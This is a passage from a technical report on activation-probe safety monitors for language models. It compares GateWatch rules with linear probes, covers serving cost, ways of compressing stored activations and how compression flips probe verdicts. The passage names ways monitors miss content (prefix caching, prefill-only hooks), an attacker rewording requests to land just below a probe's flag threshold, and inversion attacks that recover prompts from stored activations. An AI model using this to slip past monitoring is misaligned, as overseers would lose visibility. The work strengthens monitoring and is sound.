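GateWatch's five-gate rules used an average of 3.8 features and came within 1.17 points of the probe that used all 16,000, a difference that was not statistically significant over 24 tasks. However, GateWatch had access to far more of the model than that probe did. When both had the same access, GateWatch scored 7.64 points lower. An ordinary linear probe was more accurate than either method.

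On 13 tasks where the answer depended on which topics or tones appeared in the text, GateWatch beat the 16,000-feature probe by 2.57 points on average. On the 11 tasks that depended on relationships, such as whether one sentence implies another, it was 5.58 points worse. Other kinds of classifier did about equally well when Spanioli and David gave them the same few features, so the logic gates don't seem to be the problem. The rules are also only as readable as the descriptions of their features, which a language model wrote and which are sometimes vague or wrong.

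The speed test ran 1,000 classifiers at once in vLLM on one 80 GB A100, an older Nvidia accelerator. Many of the GateWatch rules were synthetic and most of the rival classifiers had random weights, so the results measure only speed and memory. The percentages are relative to vLLM running alone and apply when the classifiers read all layers and tokens.

| 1,000 classifiers | Throughput | Room for the KV cache | Data kept per request |
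|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch | 97.1% | 99.8% | 1 KiB |
| Linear probes, keeping running scores | 95.8% | 99.3% | 3.9 KiB |
| Linear probes, keeping average activations | 85.1% | 76.5% | 588 KiB |
| Small neural networks | 81.3% | 68.5% | 588 KiB |
| Probes on selected features, without gates | 66.1% | 72.2% | 439 KiB |

The two rows for linear probes show how much throughput depends on the implementation. Both versions use mean pooling, so their scores are the same apart from rounding. One version keeps an average activation for each of the 42 layers and applies the probes at the end. The other adds to each probe's score as each layer runs, and keeps only 1,000 four-byte numbers. This recovers most of the lost throughput and brings linear probes within about a percentage point of GateWatch.

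If the classifiers read only the last token at layer 20, linear probes are slightly faster than GateWatch (98.1% of normal throughput versus 97.6%). Linear probes also need less memory, because computing a single GateWatch feature takes as many weights as a whole probe. The main reason to choose GateWatch is therefore that people can read its rules. GateWatch's accuracy on real monitoring traffic is still unknown.

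### How trouble shows

Lost throughput is the easiest problem to notice, but average throughput can hide long waits for some users. At eight requests per second, GateWatch increased the 99th-percentile time per output token (the time that only the slowest 1% exceed) by 5.5%. The small neural networks increased it by 24%, and the probes on selected features almost doubled it.

Memory problems may not appear until the service is full. Memory that holds captured activations or probe weights is unavailable to the KV cache, so the engine can serve fewer requests at once. With a 2 GB buffer for DMI-Lib, an H100 running Qwen3-14B could handle 116 simultaneous requests instead of 124.

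Missing tokens are harder to notice, because the monitor still produces a score. Prefix caching is a common cause. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a standard set of instructions, the engine reuses the stored KV cache and doesn't run the model on that text again. The hook then captures nothing for those tokens, which changes the average in a mean-pooled probe and can hide a match from a maximum-pooled one. Spanioli and David turned prefix caching off for their throughput tests, so their results don't cover services that use it. A built-in vLLM feature that Yu and colleagues examined exposes activations only during prefill, so a monitor that relied on it would miss the whole reply.

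Hooks can also change the model's output slightly, because they can stop the engine from merging neighbouring operations, which changes the rounding. In Yu and colleagues' test on a small Qwen3 model, hooks on the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on queries and keys changed it when the model used 16-bit numbers.

An operator can catch many of these faults by counting the captured tokens and comparing a sample of live verdicts with those from a slower, simpler implementation. When Spanioli and David made such a comparison for GateWatch, 14 of 7,014 verdicts (0.2%) differed. They attribute the differences to rounding in features close to their thresholds.

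## Compressing the activations

In the running example, storing one layer's activations for a year costs less than replaying every exchange once only if they are compressed by a factor of about 11, to 1.5 bits per value. Rounding alone causes large errors at that rate. Methods that exploit patterns across the values can compress them further, but may discard information a probe needs.

Each relative error below is the squared length of the error x̂ − x divided by the squared length of the activation x, averaged over tokens. At 4%, the error is about a fifth as long as the activation. This figure doesn't determine how much a probe's score changes, because only the part of the error along a linear probe's weights w affects its score.

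### Keeping fewer layers or tokens

The simplest method is to drop some activations and keep the rest unchanged. Keeping one layer out of 80 reduces the data by a factor of 80. A developer who doesn't know which layer a future probe will need could keep every tenth layer, which takes 131 KB per token instead of 1.3 MB. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so a skipped layer's activations are often similar to those of neighbouring layers.

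Keeping every tenth token saves another factor of ten. That is reasonable for a mean-pooled probe, because 200 tokens give a fair estimate of the average over 2,000. A maximum-pooled probe would have a 90% chance of missing a signal that appears on a single token.

Storing one averaged vector per exchange cuts storage by a factor of 2,000, but it limits which classifiers can be trained later. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained classifiers on activations from all tokens and layers of Llama-3.2-3B to detect toxic prompts. They measured F1, which combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Fixed pooling scored 73.5, pooling with learned weights 80.5, and a small self-attention network 84.5. The order was the same on two other models. The self-attention network has 35 million parameters and the fixed-pooling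 classifier about 3,000, so some of the gain may come from its size. Still, a developer who had stored only the pooled vectors couldn't have trained either of the better classifiers.

### Rounding each number

Uniform quantization rounds each number to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. With b bits per value and one scale per vector, it works like this:

1. Find the largest absolute value in the activation, m.
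2. Set the step to s = m / (2^(b−1) − 1). With 4 bits, that is m/7.
3. Divide each value by s, round to a whole number and store it in b bits. Store s once, in 16 bits.
4. To read the activation back, multiply the whole numbers by s.

Suppose an activation has four values, (0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 7.0). At 4 bits the step is 1, so the compressor stores (1, 0, 0, 7) and loses the two values closest to zero.

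In the running example, 8 bits per value takes 8.2 KB per token and 4 bits takes 4.1 KB, compared with 16.4 KB uncompressed. No value moves by more than half a step. If the errors fall evenly within that range, their average square is s²/12, which gives

relative error ≈ C² / (12 × (2^(b−1) − 1)²)

Here C is the crest factor, the largest value divided by the root-mean-square value. A few very large coordinates raise C and make the step coarse for all the others. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports average crest factors between 7.5 and 47 at the inputs to the linear layers of five models. With a crest factor of 20, quantising to 8 bits leaves an error of about 0.2%. At 4 bits the step is almost three times the root-mean-square value, so most values round to zero and the formula no longer applies.

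Sathyanarayanan and Xu also rounded the residual stream at a single layer and let the model continue from the rounded version. At 3 bits, the models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at copying repeated sequences, compared with 68% under random noise of the same size. The damage therefore came from the pattern of the errors, since rounding sets all the small values to zero together. A linear probe could lose accuracy in the same way. Random errors partly cancel in its weighted sum, but if the evidence is spread over thousands of small values, rounding them all to zero removes it. However, they tested the model's own abilities, not classifiers reading a stored copy of the activations.

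An alternative is a scale per channel, which uses sample data to set a fixed step for each of the 8,192 positions. A position that is always large then no longer makes the others less precise, and no scale has to be stored with each token. However, an unexpectedly large value gets cut down to the highest level. Neither method is always better. Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025) note in *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* that keys in the KV cache do better with a scale per channel and values with a scale per token.

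The first token of a text often has an extremely large activation, and it is easiest to store that activation uncompressed. Doing this for the first four tokens of each exchange adds only 0.6% to the size of a 4-bit file.

### Rotating before rounding

Rotating the activation first spreads its large coordinates over all the others. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the reader can undo it exactly. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 times a common scale, so every input contributes equally in size to every output. Randomly flipping the signs of some inputs before the rotation makes an activation unlikely to line up with a row of the matrix.

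Rotating the activation (0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 7.0) with a four-by-four Hadamard matrix gives (3.9, −2.7, −3.4, 4.0). This lowers the largest value to 4.0, so the 4-bit step is 0.57 instead of 1. Rounding and rotating back gives (0.86, −0.29, 0.29, 7.14). The small values are approximately preserved, and the total squared error is about one-seventh of what it would be without rotation.

At width 8,192, a fast algorithm can rotate the activation with about 106,000 additions per token, which is negligible next to the model's 1.4 × 10^11 operations. The rotation doesn't increase the stored size. A linear probe doesn't need the original activation back, because rotating its weights in the same way gives the same score.

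After rotation, Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured crest factors of 3.5 to 3.9, about the same as for random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and relative errors of 2.1–2.6% at 4 bits. When they rotated the residual stream before rounding it to 3 bits, the models kept 98% of their copying accuracy, compared with 0.1% without rotation. With rotation, the models kept only 69% of their accuracy on a harder task, recalling which value went with which key.

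Setting the highest level at 60–70% of the largest value clips a few extremes but makes the step smaller for everything else. On Llama-3.2-3B, this halved the loss in accuracy on trivia questions. The rotation should also cover the full width. One input in Qwen3-4B has 9,728 values, a width that a common rotation library doesn't support. Rotating it in blocks of 512 left a crest factor of 7 and three to four times the error of a full rotation. The running example avoids this problem because 8,192 is a power of two.

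At 3 bits, the formula gives an error of about 13% for rotated activations. Going much lower requires a different idea. If a compressor treats the values as unrelated draws from a bell curve, information theory shows that its error at 1.5 bits per value can't be below 12.5%, however it rounds them.

### Using the correlations between values

The values in an activation aren't unrelated, and principal component analysis (PCA) exploits this. From sample activations it finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The compressor then works as follows:

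1. Subtract the average activation from the new one.
2. Compute its coordinate along each component.
3. Round each coordinate, using more bits where the variance is high and none where it is very low.
4. Pack the results and apply a lossless compressor.

Each extra bit halves the rounding step and so cuts the squared error to a quarter, so a component with four times the variance of another should get one more bit. For example, components with variances of 64, 16, 4 and 1 might get 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits. Because the most important components come first, a reader could also fetch only those and get the rest when needed.

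How much this saves depends on how unevenly activations spread over the directions. Wei and Liu (2026), in *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression*, measured that spread for two models on 16 requests. The middle column below gives the share of directions that hold 90% of the energy (total squared length). For the last column, they found the top 7.1% of directions on half the requests and measured how much energy those directions captured on the other half.

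| Activations | Directions holding 90% of energy | Energy captured on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, attention input | 0.4% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, attention output before its final projection | 2.6% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, feed-forward input | 4.4% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attention input | 3.4% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attention output before its final projection | 3.3% | 74% |
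| Qwen2.5-7B, feed-forward input | 4.4% | 66% |

The last column is more useful for planning storage. On Qwen2.5-7B's feed-forward input, 4.4% of directions held 90% of the energy in the sample, but 7.1% of directions captured only 66% of the energy on new requests. More sample data would probably narrow this gap. Wei and Liu also measured energy from zero rather than from the average activation. An offset shared by all tokens therefore counts as a highly compressible direction, even though it carries no information about any particular token.

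Retaining the same energy took about ten times as many individual coordinates as principal components. The savings therefore come from correlations between coordinates, which using a separate scale for each channel can't exploit.

If the activations in the running example resembled the two attention inputs (normalized copies of the residual stream), keeping 7.1% of their directions would leave 582 components per token. At an average of 6 bits each, these would take 437 bytes, about 1/37 of the original size, with an error of roughly 5–17%. Rotating the activations and rounding them to 3 bits would take seven times as much space for a similar error. These are rough estimates, because nobody has measured these spectra on the 70-billion-parameter model.

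### Transform coding of the KV cache

The most complete test of this approach is kvtc, a system by Staniszewski and Łańcucki that compresses the KV cache between turns of a conversation. It joins the keys from many attention heads and layers into one vector per token, applies PCA, and does the same separately for the values. An algorithm then searches for the allocation of bits across the components that gives the least total error, and many of the weaker components get no bits. A final pass with DEFLATE, the lossless method used in ZIP files, shrinks the result by another factor of 1.23 on average.

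A developer needs to fit the components only once per model and compression setting, which takes less than ten minutes on one H100 for a 12-billion-parameter model. The system leaves the first four tokens and the most recent 128 uncompressed. In tests at a compression factor of 64, rounding these tokens too could destroy the model's accuracy.

With their caches compressed by a factor of about 20, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters scored within one point of normal on the main tests. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 72.6% on a mathematics test, a drop of about one and a half standard errors, and stayed at 100% on two retrieval tests. For a 12-billion-parameter model on an H100, compressing the caches of eight 8,000-token requests took 379 ms. The model took 380 ms to produce the first new token from the compressed caches, compared with 3.1 seconds when it had to recompute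 the caches.

These results make a similar saving plausible for stored activations, but they come from compressing keys and values rather than the residual stream, and they measure how well a model continues its text rather than how well a probe works. Staniszewski and Łańcucki warn that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee accuracy on a task. For example, at a nominal factor of 32, the 8-billion-parameter model MN-Minitron kept its score of 59.1 on school mathematics, but its accuracy at looking up a value in a long text fell from 99.8% to 86.9%. At a factor of 64, its mathematics score was still 57.8, but its lookup accuracy was 59.5%.

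### High variance is not the same as useful

PCA minimizes average reconstruction error, so it keeps the directions with the most variance. A probe may read a direction with very little.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first varies a lot but has nothing to do with harm, and the second is 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text. A probe with weights (0, 1), no constant and a threshold of 0 classifies everything correctly:

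| Text | Activation | Score | After keeping one component | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (10, 1) | 1 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful | (−10, 1) | 1 | (−10, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless | (10, −1) | −1 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless | (−10, −1) | −1 | (−10, 0) | 0 |

The first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so keeping only the first preserves 99% of the variance. Every score then becomes 0, so the probe can't distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. Training a new probe doesn't help, because the two kinds of text now have identical activations. Storing only the sign of the second coordinate would have taken one bit and kept only 1% of the variance, but every verdict would have stayed correct.

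PCA is more likely to discard a direction that signals harm when harm is rare. Suppose the activation along one direction is 0 for ordinary text and 10 for a harmful request, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The variance along that direction is then about 0.01. If the other directions have an average variance of 1, PCA would rank this one far below average, even though the signal is large whenever it appears. If half the sample were harmful, the variance would be 25. A developer should therefore fit PCA on a sample that includes examples of the kinds of harm a future probe might look for.

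In tests by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, averages also hid rare losses. They rounded the inputs to every linear layer to 4 bits after a rotation, using the best setting for each model. Perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, rose by 6–16%, but accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. In three of the four models, rounding lost 43–51% of the correct answers that none of the other models got right, compared with 6–9% of those that all the others got right.

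If a probe already exists, the developer can store its score for each token in two bytes, or keep the activation's coordinate along w at high precision and compress the rest. For probes that don't exist yet, one precaution is to give the weak components a few bits instead of none. If a probe then fails, it is still hard to tell whether the compressor removed the information or the activations never contained it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports the same limitation in its results, since its full set of activations was too large to store without compression.

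### Random projection

Random projection chooses directions at random, so it needs no sample data and doesn't favour directions of high variance. The compressor generates a matrix P with k rows and 8,192 columns from a seed, and for each activation vector x it stores only the k numbers in Px.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a sufficient size for k. For any n vectors and any ε between 0 and 1, if

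k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then some linear map to k dimensions keeps the squared distance between every pair of vectors within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A suitably scaled random projection does this with high probability if k is slightly larger. The original width doesn't appear in the formula.

For the 2,000 tokens of one exchange and ε = 0.5, k is 365. At 16 bits per number, this reduces storage by a factor of 22, to 730 bytes per token. Keeping squared distances within 10% would take about 6,500 numbers per token, which would save very little space.

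A linear probe written later can still use the stored numbers if its weights are projected with the same matrix, because (Pw)·(Px) approximates w·x. The typical error is about |w||x|/√k, where the bars mean length. With k = 365, that is 5% of |w||x|. The real score may also be only a few percent of |w||x|, because most directions in 8,192 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. High-variance directions make x longer and so increase the error for every probe. Random projection therefore keeps some signal from a weak direction, but noise from the strong ones can hide it. Subtracting the average activation first reduces this noise.

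*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses random projections to check that a company serving a model runs the version it advertises. The company projects some of the model's activations to a few numbers and sends these "fingerprints" with the text. A verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, applies the same projection and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. A large distance suggests that the company altered the computation, for example by running a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. With enough numbers per fingerprint, the method detected such a model almost perfectly from two tokens.

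Detecting a KV cache stored in 8 bits was harder because this changes the activations less. On Llama-3.1-8B, fingerprints averaging 0.125 bytes per token gave an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.375 bytes gave 0.9999, both measured at false-positive rates below 1%. Fingerprints had to be much larger when the company and the verifier used different GPUs, since these produce slightly different activations even when nobody has altered anything. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, reaching the same two AUROCs with different GPUs took 1.4 and 30 bytes per token.

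DiFR verifies computations and doesn't test safety probes, so its tiny fingerprints are weak evidence of how far a monitor's activations can be compressed. The verifier has the text and the model, so it can compute the activations itself and only has to detect a difference. It can also skip most tokens and average over the rest, because an altered setting affects the whole text. A probe has no reference activations to compare against, and the evidence it needs may be in one sentence.

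### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder activates only a few features for each token, so the compressor can run the encoder and store only the index and value of each active feature. The decoder then scales each active feature's direction by its value and adds the results to approximate the original activation.

For example, identifying one feature in a list of 65,536 takes 16 bits. If 64 features are active for a token and each value takes another 8 bits, the token takes 192 bytes, 85 times less than the original activations. Running the encoder adds almost 1% to the model's arithmetic.

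The error depends on how well the feature list covers the activations, so no general figure applies. Training an autoencoder minimizes average error, so a rare kind of harm may have no feature of its own. In the GateWatch tests, a probe on all 16,000 features was about two percentage points less accurate than a linear probe on the activations.

A developer can check individual features as well as the average error. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) applies one fixed autoencoder to a model's activations on the same tokens before and after compressing the model's weights, then measures how well each feature's values correlate between the two. The same check would work on original and restored activations.

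### Guaranteeing a maximum error

All the methods so far either aim for a small average error or offer a guarantee that depends on the vector. An error-bounded compressor lets the user set a limit, ε, in advance and guarantees that no value changes by more than ε. Scientists use such compressors for the output of large simulations.

A common design predicts each value from values it has already coded, rounds the difference to the nearest multiple of 2ε, and gives shorter codes to more frequent results. The rounding changes each value by at most ε, so one can calculate how much a given probe's score could change.

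The file size is what varies. In a simulation, neighbouring points have similar values, so prediction works well. The order of the coordinates in an activation is arbitrary, so there is less to predict. Without prediction, a rotated activation takes about 3 bits per value if ε is a quarter of the root-mean-square value, and its relative error is about 2%. With ε at a tenth of the root-mean-square value, it takes 4.4 bits and the error falls to 0.3%. (If the limit has to hold after rotating back, the compressor must check the restored values, because rotation can concentrate many small errors in one coordinate.)

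The table gives approximate sizes for one layer of the example's 2,000-token exchange:

| Method | Size | Saving | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 32.8 MB | – | Nothing |
| 8 bits, no rotation | 16.4 MB | 2× | 0.2% error at a crest factor of 20 |
| 4 bits after rotation | 8.2 MB | 4× | About 2% error |
| Error-bounded, ε a quarter of root-mean-square | 6.2 MB | 5× | About 2% error, with a maximum per value |
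| Every tenth token | 3.3 MB | 10× | Nine tokens in ten |
| Random projection to 365 numbers | 1.5 MB | 22× | Squared distances can change by 50% |
| 582 principal components | 0.9 MB | 37× | Perhaps 5–17% error, mostly in low-variance directions |
| 64 sparse features | 0.4 MB | 85× | Whatever the feature list can't express |
| One averaged vector | 16 KB | 2,000× | All differences between tokens |

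Only the last four options save more than the factor of 11 needed to match one replay a year, and all four can destroy a signal that some probe depends on. If only 1% of exchanges are ever re-read, the required factor rises to about 1,100, and only the averaged vector is small enough. The average error doesn't show whether a probe will still give the same results after compression, so that has to be measured directly.

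### Stored activations can reveal the prompt

Someone with access to the model can often turn compressed activations back into text, even though they look like meaningless numbers, so treating them as a privacy boundary is a mistake. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes how systems often do this, sending or caching activations so that the text itself never leaves a trusted machine.

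*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and uses this to recover prompts exactly. Its algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text one token at a time, in order. At each position, it adds candidate tokens from the vocabulary to the text recovered so far and runs the model on each until it finds the one whose activation matches the stored one.

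This proof covers exact activations, and rounding could in principle make two prompts' activations identical. But at the rates above, the compressed activations keep more than enough bits to distinguish them. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits, and even the sparse code keeps 1,536 bits per token. An attacker could search for the prompt whose activations match most closely instead of exactly.

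Bell (2026) also found that prompts remain distinguishable when few dimensions are kept (*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*). In ten models, Bell projected activations onto 128 directions and measured the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. The distance shrank roughly in proportion to the square root of the share of dimensions kept, so keeping 128 of 4,096 dimensions leaves about 18% of the original distance.

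Storing only one token's activation doesn't solve the problem either, since *Rep2Text* (2025) recovers information about a text from its last token's activation alone. Applying a fixed secret rotation to the activations doesn't protect them reliably, because *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) trains a model to recover hidden prompts from activations that have undergone an unknown linear transformation.

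Adding noise to activations can keep an attacker from recovering the text, but it also makes the activations less useful. Bell recovered 94% of short GPT-2 texts exactly from clean activations and none after adding one carefully shaped kind of noise. None of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. Some settings looked private only against a weak attacker. With one setting on Mistral-7B, a simple attacker identified 7% of prompts, but an attacker who knew the shape of the noise identified all of them. Bell measured usefulness by how well the model could still predict the next token, so a probe might tolerate more noise or less.

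A developer should therefore give stored activations the same encryption, access limits and retention period as the conversations they came from. If a user has the right to have a conversation deleted, the developer must also delete the activations from it.

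## Using the margin to tell whether a verdict can change

Compression changes a verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. Whether an error does this depends on its size relative to the margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold. If the margin is larger than the most compression could have changed the score, the verdict can't have changed, and checking this doesn't require the original activations.

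### The worst case

A compression error e = x̂ − x moves a linear probe's score by w·e, so the verdict stays the same whenever

margin > |w·e|

Someone with both the original and the compressed copy can simply compute w·e. A later reader has only the copy and needs an upper limit, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality provides:

|w·e| ≤ |w| × |e|

The reader can apply this test to the restored score. If that score's distance from the threshold is greater than the limit, the original score must be on the same side of the threshold.

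Suppose the hidden width is 8,192, as in the running example, and the compressor rounds with a step of 0.1. Suppose also that w has length 1 and its weights are equal in size. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.05, so e has a length of at most 0.05 × √8,192 = 4.53, and the score can move by up to 4.53. It moves that far when every error has size 0.05 and the same sign as its weight.

Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. If the errors are uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05, their root-mean-square size is 0.1/√12 ≈ 0.029. If they are also uncorrelated, the weighted sum w·e has the same root-mean-square size, because the squared weights add up to 1.

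The worst case is √(3d) times the typical error, where d is the hidden width, which here comes to 157 times. If all d contributions push the score in the same direction, their sum grows in proportion to d, whereas contributions with random signs mostly cancel and their sum grows only with √d. Storing the actual length of the error vector e with each token would take two bytes and lower the worst-case limit to about 2.6, which is still 90 times the typical error.

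Very few cases pass a test this strict. Suppose a last-token probe's scores for harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. An unflagged harmless exchange then has a margin above 4.53 only if it scores below −2.2, and only 1.4% of harmless exchanges score that low.

### A probabilistic bound from random dither

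Ordinary rounding doesn't guarantee that errors cancel, because the same activation always produces the same errors and these can line up with w. This can happen when coarse rounding sets many small values to zero.

Random dither prevents this by adding noise before rounding and subtracting it afterwards:

1. From a stored seed, generate a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 (half a step each way) for each value.
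2. Add it to the value, round the sum and store the result.
3. When reading the value back, regenerate the random number and subtract it.

Each error is then equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, whatever the activation was, and is independent of the other errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of such independent errors is likely to stray from zero. For a step s and any distance t, it gives

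probability that |w·e| ≥ t is at most 2 × exp(−2t² / (s²|w|²))

With s = 0.1 and |w| = 1, the right-hand side falls to one in a million at t = 0.27. A margin of 0.27 is therefore enough, whereas the worst case requires 4.53. The required margin doesn't depend on the hidden width. With this margin, 98.5% of harmless exchanges in the bell-curve example pass the test, up from 1.4%.

The 0.27 figure is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each error. Treating w·e as normally distributed would give about 0.14, but this approximation is not guaranteed to hold.

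The required margin is proportional to the step and to the length of w. For example, if a rotated activation has a root-mean-square value of 1 and a largest value of 3.7, rounding it to 4 bits uses a step of about 0.53. The worst-case error is then 24, the typical error is 0.15, and the one-in-a-million margin is 1.4.

The guarantee also requires that the compressor not clip any values, since clipping can cause errors larger than half a step. The probe's weights must not depend on the dither, so the bound doesn't cover a probe trained on the same dithered activations it later scores. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (Xiao and Cao, 2026) gives a similar bound that allows for errors with a nonzero average. An average error towards the threshold leaves less margin for the random error.

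### Estimating how many verdicts flip

Dither shows which individual verdicts are safe. Before choosing a compression setting, a developer may also want to know the flip rate, which depends on how many scores are close to the threshold.

Suppose compression raises every score by 0.02. The verdicts that change are those with scores less than 0.02 below the threshold. Their share is roughly 0.02 times the density of scores there, meaning the share of scores per unit of score. If compression lowers every score by 0.02, the same number of verdicts change on the other side. Averaging over errors of all sizes gives

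flip rate ≈ density of scores at the threshold × mean absolute score error

A developer can estimate the density of scores at the threshold by counting the scores close to it. If 1% of scores are within 0.1 of the threshold on either side, a band 0.2 wide, the density is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.029, the mean absolute error is 0.023, and the flip rate is 0.05 × 0.023, or about 0.12%.

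*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives the same relation with an added factor of one half, because it uses the density of margins, which are never negative. Scores on both sides of the threshold contribute to the same small margins, so near zero this density is twice the density of scores at the threshold, and the two formulas agree.

The estimate assumes that the errors don't depend on the margin and that the density hardly changes over the distance an error can move a score. Xiao and Cao prove a looser bound that needs neither assumption. For any distance τ, the flip rate is at most the share of margins up to τ plus the share of errors of at least τ. In the example, setting τ to 0.19 limits the flip rate to about 2%. That is 17 times the estimate, but it holds even if the largest errors fall on the cases with the smallest margins.

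### Thresholds with few false alarms

A low false-positive rate puts the threshold in the tail of the harmless scores, where scores are sparse. Few harmless verdicts flip there, but there are also few flags, so flips make up a larger share of the flags. The table uses the same bell curve and mean absolute error as before.

| False-positive rate | Density at the threshold | Flips per million harmless exchanges | Flips relative to flags |
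|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.103 | 2,400 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.027 | 610 | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0034 | 78 | 7.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0004 | 9 | 9.1% |

About half of these flips add a flag and half remove one, so the number of false alarms hardly changes, although some of the flagged exchanges are different. The one-in-a-million test is also less useful for flagged exchanges than for traffic as a whole. At a 1% false-positive rate, 98.5% of all harmless exchanges pass the test, but only 47% of false alarms do, because most false alarms score just above the threshold.

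Verdicts on harmful exchanges can flip much more often than verdicts on harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, so the threshold was close to the middle of the scores for those cases. If those scores also followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the density of scores at the threshold would be 0.39 and 0.9% of the verdicts would flip, about 15 times the rate for harmless exchanges. A developer should therefore measure the density separately for the two groups.

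An attacker can deliberately place a request near the threshold by rewording it until it just avoids a flag. Research on algorithmic recourse, the smallest change that would reverse a model's decision about someone, covers similar cases. In *When Bits Break Recourse*, Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) found such changes with an uncompressed model and applied them to a compressed one. On a standard income dataset, 12.1% of the changes no longer worked. Training the compressed model to preserve them reduced this to 6.1% at similar accuracy. An average flip rate measured on ordinary traffic could miss this problem.

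### Evidence from compressed models and vectors

Margin reasoning has mostly been tested by compressing a model's weights or computations rather than its stored activations. That is probably a harder test, because the resulting errors pass through many layers before they affect a decision, whereas an error in a stored activation changes a linear probe's score directly.

Compression changes about half of near-tied choices, much as the theory predicts. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports results for LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in several tokens at once. Among choices with margins below 0.1, compression changed 47% of LLaDA's and 51% of Dream's. A bell curve with one fitted width matched the flip rates across all margins to within 0.1 percentage points on average for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream.

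Xiao and Cao compressed vectors directly, for software that searches for the stored item most similar to a query. Compression changed 48.6% of comparisons when the margin was less than a quarter of the typical error, and none of the 309 comparisons with margins above five times the typical error.

Average fidelity was again a poor guide to how many comparisons would be wrong. On one set of text vectors, rotating the vectors before rounding raised the rank correlation between compressed and true distances from 0.75 to 0.91, but it also raised the share of wrong comparisons from 5.8% to 8.8%. Without rotation, much of the error was common to both distances and cancelled when the software compared them. A probe compares its score with a fixed threshold, so a common error doesn't cancel unless the developer refits the threshold on compressed activations.

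Predictions based on the bell curve can be badly wrong. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which give a reply a single score, much as a probe does. In all 30 combinations of model and compressor, at least 88.9% of flips had margins below twice the typical error, and the bell curve predicted too many flips. But when ordinary language models acted as judges, some decisions flipped at margins of three to five times the typical error. For one small model, the bell curve predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

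### Sirius-Tiamat: margins as predictors of flips

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) ran a detailed test on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text, a question and several possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. They compressed Laya in many ways and counted how often its top answer differed from the full-precision version's. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two answers.

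For each compressed version, a straight line was fitted to predict the new margins from the original ones, using half of 1,494 synthetic items. That line was then used to predict how many decisions would flip in the other half. In the table, AUROC measures how well a small original margin distinguishes the decisions that flipped from those that did not.

| Change to the model | Spread of margin errors | Observed flips | Predicted flips | AUROC |
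|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| 6-bit weights | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.98 |
| 5-bit weights | 0.74 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 0.97 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 0.91 |
| 3-bit weights | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% | 0.78 |
| Top 4 layers deleted | 0.94 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 0.98 |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 0.21 | 2.4% | 11.6% | 0.91 |

The original margin is a good guide to which decisions will flip, though less so as the errors grow. Predictions of how many will flip are also fairly accurate for rounding, though mostly somewhat low. They fail for deleted layers, probably because deletion rescales the margins in a way a straight line can't describe. After Khan and Tiwari deleted eight layers, the margins shrank to about a tenth of their size, but the top answer usually stayed the same.

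Coarse rounding also reduced the margins on average, by 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, so the errors did not average out to zero. Some of this reduction may arise because the margin compares the top answer with the best of several rivals, and random errors tend to raise a maximum. A probe that compares one score with a threshold avoids this effect unless it uses maximum pooling, which also takes a maximum.

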